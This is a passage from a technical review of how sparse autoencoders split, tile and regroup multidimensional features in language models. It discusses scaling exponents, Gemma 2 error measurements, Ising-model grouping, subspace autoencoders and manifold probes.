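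This slope probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The loss includes the penalty, which applies even when a latent points exactly at the activation. With the penalty weight of 0.1 that Michaud and colleagues used, the loss on a sphere of radius 1 can't go below 0.0975. That constant flattens the measured slope but doesn't affect the best allocation, which depends only on how much the next latent reduces the loss.

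The part of the loss that tiling can remove should shrink faster. On a manifold of intrinsic dimension $d$, the spacing between $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of the spacing, so the relevant $\beta$ is about $2/d$. (Brill's model has an exponent of the same form, a constant divided by the intrinsic dimension.) So $\beta$ is about 2 for a circle and 1/3 for a surface with six intrinsic dimensions. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, only features with more than four intrinsic dimensions would put an SAE in the pathological regime. Weekdays, colours and character counts all have well under four.

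### Varying magnitude

Michaud and colleagues then let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, and the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension of the feature's subspace, or about four for a flat circle. The SAEs probably used one latent for each perpendicular direction and another for its opposite, since a latent's strength can't be negative. The result was the same for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold.

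They consider this the strongest argument against pathological scaling in practice. The magnitudes of real features seem to vary, as in the cones that Engels and colleagues found for days and months. If SAEs behave the same way on such features as they did on the toy data, each feature takes up a small, fixed number of latents, leaving the rest for other features.

The result may depend on how the encoder chooses which latents to activate. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.87, the cosine of 30°, responds only within 30° of its direction. But an activation at distance 2 from the origin passes that threshold even when it is 60° away, and one at distance 0.5 never passes it. A fixed threshold therefore selects a fixed range of angles only if the radius is also fixed.

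TopK SAEs instead keep the latents with the largest values. At least if the encoder adds no constants, scaling an activation doesn't change which latents those are, so a TopK SAE might still tile a circle of varying radius. Michaud and colleagues report toy experiments only for the ReLU and JumpReLU designs. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama with a mix of SAE designs that included TopK, but their results don't show whether the number of latents per manifold keeps growing with the dictionary.

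### Which regime are real SAEs in?

Michaud and colleagues say they don't know. A power law in the loss doesn't settle the question, because their model predicts one in both regimes. The loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is smaller and as $N^{-\beta}$ when $\beta$ is smaller.

Measuring $\alpha$ directly requires the frequencies of the features, but researchers can observe only the frequencies of latents. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they were active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents match features one to one.

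That looks like a mistake. In their model, frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. Since $\beta$ is positive, a negative $\alpha$ would put these SAEs in the regime where the number of features grows as fast as the number of latents. The slopes can't establish this, though, because tiling replaces one common feature with many rarer latents, which flattens the curve and makes $\alpha$ look smaller than it is.

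They also suggest a more speculative estimate of $\alpha$. If language models improve with size because they learn ever rarer features, the exponents of that improvement should equal $\alpha$, and published values are 0.07 and 0.34. Nobody has confirmed that the features inside a model follow a power law. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data for SAEs, uses one by default because concepts in natural data follow power laws.

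The other exponent, $\beta$, depends on the shapes of real feature manifolds, which are mostly unknown. Michaud and colleagues are unsure what happens with curves that ripple through many dimensions, such as the one that represents character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The larger dictionaries that Gurnee and colleagues trained didn't divide that curve much more finely, so the extra latents apparently represent other things.

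Heavy tiling should also be visible in the dictionary, because latents packed along a manifold point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 model. Latents had closer neighbours than random directions would, but few neighbours were extremely close. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined further, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never activated in over 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold with these latents and then lost one of each pair during training.

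An SAE for Inception-v1, an image model, had many more near-identical neighbours. These may just be duplicates, which a penalty on total activation strength does little to prevent.

The test detects fine tiling of circles well, since 26 or more evenly spaced latents would have neighbours with cosine similarity above 0.97. It is less sensitive to the high-dimensional manifolds that could cause the most trouble. Even among 10,000 latents pointing in random directions in a seven-dimensional subspace, a latent and its nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, and evenly spread latents would be further apart.

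### Does training find the best allocation?

The allocation model describes the best possible SAE, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial features that systematically occur together. In a simple case with two such features, theory shows that the lowest-loss solution merges them. None of the 200 SAEs merged features or recovered the full set. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their directions were far from the true ones, and they used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features. Neither regime describes such an SAE, because it doesn't allocate its latents to features.

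The strength of the penalty can also determine whether a count levels off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a network with 64 hidden neurons that learned three small tasks, so it could contain only a limited number of meaningful features. For SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, the feature count levelled off when the penalty weight was at least 0.1, though at 10 the features disappeared. At 0.01 the count kept growing with the dictionary, which the paper attributes to splitting. In a language model, a growing count would be harder to interpret, because it could also come from rare features that the smaller dictionaries had missed.

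### How error falls at each layer of Gemma 2

The error of an SAE is much easier to measure than the number of features it finds. Zaher and colleagues used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, to test whether the geometry of a layer's activations predicts how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. At a fixed number of active latents, they describe the error as

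$$\text{error} = A\,n^{-q} + B,$$

where $n$ is the number of latents, $q$ is the width exponent and $B$ is a floor that extra latents can't remove. Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes in common, too few to fit a floor, so for the comparison across layers they set $B$ to zero and estimated $q$ at 50 active latents.

They measured geometry on 50,000 activations per layer and error on separate text. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. For curvature, they found the main local directions around each point and measured how much more variance lay outside them among its 200 nearest neighbours than among its 30 nearest. On a flat surface the two amounts would be about the same. They also measured how much the local directions turn between neighbours and how much the local dimension varies, but these were closely related to the first two measures.

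Layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had smaller width exponents, so their error fell more slowly as width grew. A regression on curvature fitted to the 2B model predicted the 9B model's exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and one fitted to the 9B model predicted the 2B model's with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

Geometry and error both change gradually with depth, so they could correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. To test for this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers, dropped the layer on either side of each block, and compared geometry with several smooth functions of depth. The table gives the $R^2$ for all layers and for the held-out blocks. A negative value means the prediction was worse than using the average.

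| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held out | 9B, all layers | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (cubic curve) | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The cubic curve was the best of the depth-only predictors on held-out layers. They also shifted the profile of exponents along the layers, which keeps its smoothness but breaks its alignment with geometry. The true alignment did better than every shifted one ($p = 0.038$ for 2B and 0.024 for 9B, the lowest values possible with so few layers). However, after they fitted a flexible curve in depth to all the layers, geometry couldn't predict the residuals, so the effects of depth and geometry can't be fully separated.

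To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues made 150 artificial manifolds with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and independently chosen curvature, and trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the SAEs grew, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest size, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

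This suggests that curvature predicts the exponents in Gemma mainly because it raises the error floor, which makes the error appear to fall more slowly. At the three layers of the 2B model with enough dictionary sizes to fit a floor, the exponent was nearly constant (0.38 to 0.40) when the fit included a floor, but ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12 when it didn't. Zaher and colleagues call the remaining error a "geometric wall", though they don't claim to know whether it would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. The largest Gemma Scope SAEs were also trained on only about a quarter of the data they probably needed, so some of their error may come from incomplete training.

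The controlled experiment supports one part of the allocation model because, when each SAE had a single manifold to represent, the error fell at a rate that depended mostly on intrinsic dimension. The Gemma results are harder to connect to features because they describe the activations of a whole layer, in which many features are active at once. A high intrinsic dimension there doesn't mean that any one feature is high-dimensional. The curvature measure is also hard to connect to features, since going from 30 neighbours to 200 brings in inputs with different sets of active features, which adds variance in new directions even if every feature is a ray.

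We also can't infer from the width exponent how many features an SAE has found. If the exponent is 0.2, a hundredfold larger SAE could find a hundred times as many features (if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is larger) or only forty times as many (if $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5).

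## Can the pieces be regrouped and counted as one feature?

An SAE that uses nine latents for the days of the week would still give the right count if a researcher could group the nine into one feature. This requires a rule for deciding which latents belong to the same feature without knowing the feature in advance. Existing rules compare either the latents' directions or the inputs on which they are active. Another approach replaces the SAE with a model whose units can each represent a whole circle or curve.

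### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues link each pair of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold $T$. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents connected by links, directly or through other latents, form a cluster. For each cluster, they rebuild activations from its latents alone, skipping inputs that activate none of them. They then look for circles in the rebuilt activations, by eye or with their irreducibility indices.

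They also argue that an irreducible feature should end up in a single cluster. Because the sparsity penalty favours splitting, a large enough SAE will learn many latents in a two-dimensional feature's plane. Neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so thresholding keeps the links between them. Latents on opposite sides of a circle have a similarity of −1, but a chain of neighbours connects them.

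The method therefore works only if the SAE has split the feature finely enough. If an SAE captured a circle with two perpendicular latents, their similarity would be 0, and the circle would appear as two clusters of one latent each.

The next table shows how many clusters four idealised arrangements of evenly spaced latents would produce. In the cone, half of each direction's squared length lies along a shared axis. The six-dimensional curve combines waves of one, two and three cycles in equal parts and stands in for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count.

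| Arrangement of latents | Similarity of neighbours | Clusters at $T = 0.25$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 on a flat circle | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 on a cone | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 on the six-dimensional curve | 0.27 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 on the six-dimensional curve | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Haiku has ten latents for its character count, so at a threshold of 0.5 this method might split the count into ten features. The real similarities between the latents could be higher, since the count doesn't wrap around and the latents' ranges widen. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, because Gurnee and colleagues found that larger dictionaries divided the curve in much the same way.

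A low threshold causes the opposite error. If weekday and month latents shared the axis of the cone, every weekday latent would have a similarity of 0.5 with every month latent. A threshold of 0.4 would then merge the two features, because one link is enough to join two clusters.

Engels and colleagues also used spectral clustering, which groups latents so that similarities are strong within groups and weak between them. It separated GPT-2's days, months and years, but it normally needs the number of clusters as an input, so the 1,000 clusters they report for GPT-2 are presumably a number they chose, not an estimate of how many features the layer has. They say they may have found so few multidimensional features because their clustering isn't powerful enough.

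Dalili and Mahdavi measured how redundant such clusters are. For each cluster with more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2, where they used spectral clustering, and 1.67 for Mistral 7B, where they used a threshold of 0.5. These figures overstate the redundancy somewhat, because ten perpendicular directions would give a ratio of 1.25. They also can't be used to correct a feature count, because they measure latents per dimension and a feature can have several dimensions.

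### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues object that decoder directions don't reliably show which latents belong to the same manifold. Latents that cover adjacent stretches of a curve can point in quite different directions, as in the third row of the table, and latents that capture a subspace compactly may be nearly perpendicular. They propose grouping latents by their activity instead.

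Counting how often two latents are active together isn't enough, because frequent latents overlap by chance. Two unrelated latents that are each active on half of all inputs are both active on a quarter of them. Two rare latents that are always active together, but only on 1% of inputs, would have a lower count.

To separate frequency from direct links, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be +1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each combination of active and inactive latents the probability

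$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ describes its direct link with latent $j$. If the other latents stay fixed, the odds that latent $i$ is active are

$$\exp\Big(2h_i + 2\sum_{j} J_{ij}s_j\Big),$$

so turning on latent $j$ multiplies these odds by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.5 makes them about 7.4 times as high, and a coupling of −0.5 reduces them by the same factor. A coupling of zero means that the two latents are independent once we know the state of all the others.

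This also removes some indirect links. Suppose a general latent for dates tends to be active alongside both weekday and month latents. The weekday and month latents would then seem related, but their coupling could be zero because the date latent explains the relationship. The correction works only if the dictionary contains a latent for the common cause. If the weekday and month latents both depend on a topic that no latent represents, the model will include a direct link between them.

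The signs of the couplings should depend on how the SAE represents a manifold. They should be mostly positive in compact capture, where the latents are active together; negative in shattering, where the latents are rarely active together; and mixed in dilution. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the size of their couplings and ignore the sign, since latents that exclude each other may also belong together.

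To tell the regimes apart, they average the signs of the couplings over all pairs in a group and compare the result with a threshold $\tau$, which they do not specify. If neighbouring latents in Haiku's character count had positive couplings and all other pairs had negative ones, 9 of the 45 pairs would be positive and 36 negative, for an average of −0.6. That would be closer to shattering if $\tau$ is 0.5 and to dilution if it is 0.7. Both regimes also require a group much larger than the embedding dimension, and the character count has only ten latents in six dimensions.

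### How well does the Ising model work?

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity: cosine similarity of decoder directions, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, the correlation between the latents' strengths, pointwise mutual information (which compares how often two latents are active together with what chance would predict), and the Ising couplings. They used nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature, which they selected with the help of labelled data. A good measure should score the nine pairs from the same manifold high and the other 27 pairs low.

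The Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation of strengths failed. This supports the objection to grouping by direction, but it isn't evidence that the Ising model is better than the much simpler conditional probability. The test was also easy in one respect, because colours, weekdays and temperatures are largely unrelated. It didn't include months, which a method could easily confuse with weekdays.

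The full search covered far more pairs, about 537 million, because the researchers applied the Ising method to an SAE with 32,768 latents. Calculating the Ising model's probabilities exactly would require a sum over all combinations of active latents, so they fitted the model by predicting each latent's state from the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings. They then used the Louvain method to divide the latents into groups, aiming for more links within each group than chance would produce. Finally, they checked whether a few principal components explained most of each group's variation.

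The search recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had described before, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues present the search as a way to generate hypotheses about what a model represents. They don't name days among the recovered manifolds, although the three selected weekday latents had grouped together in the small comparison.

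Mutual exclusion may be hard to detect for rare latents. The SAE has about 64 active latents per token, so an average latent is active on 0.2% of tokens. Two such latents would be active together about four times in a million tokens if they were independent, and never if they excluded each other. We would need about 5 million tokens to tell these cases apart with less than one expected error among the 537 million pairs of latents. For latents ten times rarer, we would need about 500 million. Positive couplings are easier to detect because they produce many more joint activations than chance.

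Exclusion also isn't specific to manifolds. A "Monday" token isn't "March" or "poodle" either, so latents for any of these words could exclude each other. The exclusion between weekdays stands out more when another latent indicates that the token is a weekday, since each day's latent then has a fairly high chance of being active.

The method doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance, but other choices affect that number. A stronger penalty removes more couplings and can break up a group, while the standard Louvain method tends to merge small groups in a large network. In a network with 100,000 equal links, two groups with 20 link ends each would share only 0.002 links by chance, so a single real link could merge them. The seven weekdays could count as one feature, as several fragments, or as part of a larger calendar feature. Haiku's ten character-count latents are better connected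 because most counts activate two of them at once, so they would probably stay together unless the penalty removed those links.

Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". They found that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds, whereas regrouping works best when a manifold's latents either all act together or clearly exclude each other. Latents that respond to several things also link unrelated groups.

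After identifying a group, they did find a more faithful way to show the shape of the days and colours. They projected the original activations onto the space spanned by the group's directions, whereas Engels and colleagues had rebuilt activations from the group's latents alone.

### Autoencoders built from subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi avoid having to regroup latents by training an autoencoder whose basic unit is a subspace, or group. Each group has $r$ decoder directions and $r$ strengths, which can be negative. For each activation, only the $s$ groups with the largest overall strength stay active. Because this limit applies to whole groups, an active group can use several directions at once, so one group can rebuild a whole circle.

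If $E_k$ is the encoder of group $k$, $D_k$ its decoder and $G$ the set of active groups, training minimises the average of

$$\Big\|h - \sum_{k\in G} D_kE_kh\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \|D_kE_k\|_* ,$$

plus a term that keeps rarely active groups in use. The norm with the star is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It rises with the number of dimensions a group uses, so it encourages groups to use no more than they need.

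This penalty also discourages splitting a feature across groups. A group that rebuilds a plane almost perfectly adds about $2\lambda$ to the loss. If two groups divided a circle, each would still have to rebuild points that span the plane, so together they would add about $4\lambda$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the solution with the lowest loss uses a single group, provided that the group size is at least the dimension of the feature's subspace, the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere, only one group can be active, and $\lambda$ is small enough.

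Their simulations with a circle, a sphere and a helix come close to these conditions. Each shape was covered by one group, whereas standard SAEs of the same width split it among many latents.

But the theorem covers only one feature, so it doesn't show that a group in a language model will represent just one. Groups may combine related features, because only a limited number of groups can be active at once, and using one group for several features leaves more groups for other things.

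### What the groups contain in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi trained subspace autoencoders on one layer each of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They compared them with existing SAEs that had been trained on about twice as much text. In GPT-2, the subspace autoencoder explained 98.8% of the variance with 60 active directions, while the SAE explained 99.1% with 60 active latents. In Mistral, the subspace autoencoder explained 98.6% with 80 active directions, while an SAE explained 96.7% with 285 active latents.

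They also tested for absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of the role of a more general one. For instance, a latent for words beginning with "s" might stay inactive on "snake" because a snake latent already contains that information. On a first-letter test, absorption fell from 37.2% to 6.6% in GPT-2 and from 24.0% to 18.3% in Mistral.

A fairer comparison used six designs trained on the same GPT-2 data. The subspace autoencoder had an absorption of 4.6%, while the best SAE had 11.4%. The subspace autoencoder scored 0.833 on an automated interpretability test, about the same as the best SAEs' 0.831 and 0.840, and explained slightly less variance than any of them. Some of the reduction in absorption may come from the design, since all the strengths in an active group are normally non-zero, so one direction can't easily stay inactive while the others respond.

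The GPT-2 result most relevant to counting is a group of six directions that responds to days, months, seasons and years. Dalili and Mahdavi present it as a consolidation of the 35 latents in Engels and colleagues' clusters for days, months and years, but it also combines features that were in separate clusters. A single token is normally either a weekday or a month, so the group would count as more than one feature by Engels and colleagues' mixture condition. If the group were counted as one feature, weekdays wouldn't have a feature of their own.

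The group probably doesn't contain everything that GPT-2 represents about the calendar either. If days, months and years each form a cone in three directions, together they need nine directions, or seven if they share the axis along which strength varies. Dalili and Mahdavi also found that it takes 14 directions to explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations for a set of calendar prompts, although some of that variance may come from the surrounding sentences.

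They found the group by ranking all 2,048 groups by how well their overall strength distinguished calendar words from other words. This shows that the group is highly selective, but other groups could also represent days or months. They then fitted a linear map that placed the average activations for the twelve months around a circle, and the seasons came out in the right order. This is weak evidence of a circle, because such a map could reproduce about half the variance in the circle's coordinates even from twelve random points in six dimensions.

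Groups in other areas are similarly broad. One in Mistral responds to cities, countries and continents, and one labelled sports contains terms for fighting, championships and athletics in separate regions. These groups look more like topics with several features than single multidimensional features.

### How group size affects the count

The number of groups depends on choices made before training. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi divided 12,288 directions into 2,048 groups of six. Dividing the same directions into groups of three would give 4,096 groups, and groups of twelve would give 1,024. For Mistral, they used 4,096 groups of eight. The penalty can reduce the number of dimensions a group uses, but it can reduce the number of groups only by leaving some unused.

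Group size also affects what counts as a feature. A weekday cone occupies three directions, so it needs at least two groups of two, but it would leave half of a group of six free for other features. Haiku's character count occupies about six directions, so it could fit in one group of six but not one group of four. A researcher who doesn't know the features' dimensions can't choose a size that separates all of them, because groups large enough for the character count can combine several smaller features.

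A subspace also doesn't show how a feature's values are arranged within it. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they can identify a group's subspace without knowing its internal coordinates. A continuous circle, seven separate points and two independent rays could each occupy the same plane and count as one group.

### Bilinear autoencoders

*Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses latents that each respond to a quadratic function of the activation instead of a linear one. For example, a latent that computes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value at every point on a circle centered on the origin, so it can detect the whole circle, while an ordinary latent can respond to only part of it.

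Such a latent doesn't show where on the circle the activation is. Describing the position requires the three products $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$, and even these are the same for opposite points. On an evenly spaced circle of months, January and July would be indistinguishable unless the model also included linear terms. Days of the week wouldn't have this problem, because no two of seven evenly spaced points are opposite each other.

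The count again depends on what a researcher treats as a unit. The weekdays could be represented by one latent that detects the circle or by three that describe positions in its plane. For the character count, one latent could measure the total squared strength in the six-dimensional subspace, but describing every position could take 21 products. The single latent also can't distinguish Haiku's curve from other points in that subspace at the same distance from the origin.

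### Starting from a known concept

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids grouping by starting with a known concept. His method, the Manifold Probe, requires a set of activations $x$, each labelled with a value $z$ of the concept, such as a year. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the year itself. The Manifold Probe instead looks for any smooth function of the year that a linear readout can predict well. It minimises the average of

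$$\big(f(z) - w\cdot x - b\big)^2$$

over the function $f$, the readout direction $w$ and the constant $b$. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would give a perfect but useless prediction. The method then finds a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For a concept that lies on a flat circle, the first two functions would be a sine and a cosine.

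A second regression finds how the activation changes with each function, which gives a direction $u_k$ for each $f_k$. The estimated manifold is

$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z) + \dots + u_df_d(z).$$

The proof that this recovers the right manifold assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is often unrealistic. For example, if the disco songs in the sample were mostly from the 1970s, a direction for disco could become part of the estimated curve for time.

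Modell tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. Some of the functions it found were easier to predict from the activations than the year or coordinates themselves. He could influence which release year the model gave for a work by steering activations along the curve for time, so the model appears to use at least part of the curve.

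The probe can't count unknown features, because the researcher chooses the concept and its range of values before fitting the probe. It can estimate how many directions a concept occupies, but the estimate depends on a cutoff. A researcher can set $d$ directly or keep adding functions until they no longer predict new data better than the average does.

For weekdays, this second rule could give six dimensions instead of the circle's two. Seven values allow six uncorrelated functions with mean zero, and a linear readout that reliably identifies every day can predict all six. The character count has 150 values, so it allows up to 149 such functions. Directions beyond the six that Gurnee and colleagues found could still predict some function of the count slightly better than chance, and the probe would then give more than six dimensions for one feature.

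The functions also depend on how we describe the manifold. Modell rotated the five most predictable functions of time to make each close to zero over most of the range, and the rotated functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For location, he rotated 32 functions, many of which then picked out individual US states. The rotation doesn't change the estimated manifold, so the same curve can look like one continuous representation of time or a set of features for different decades.
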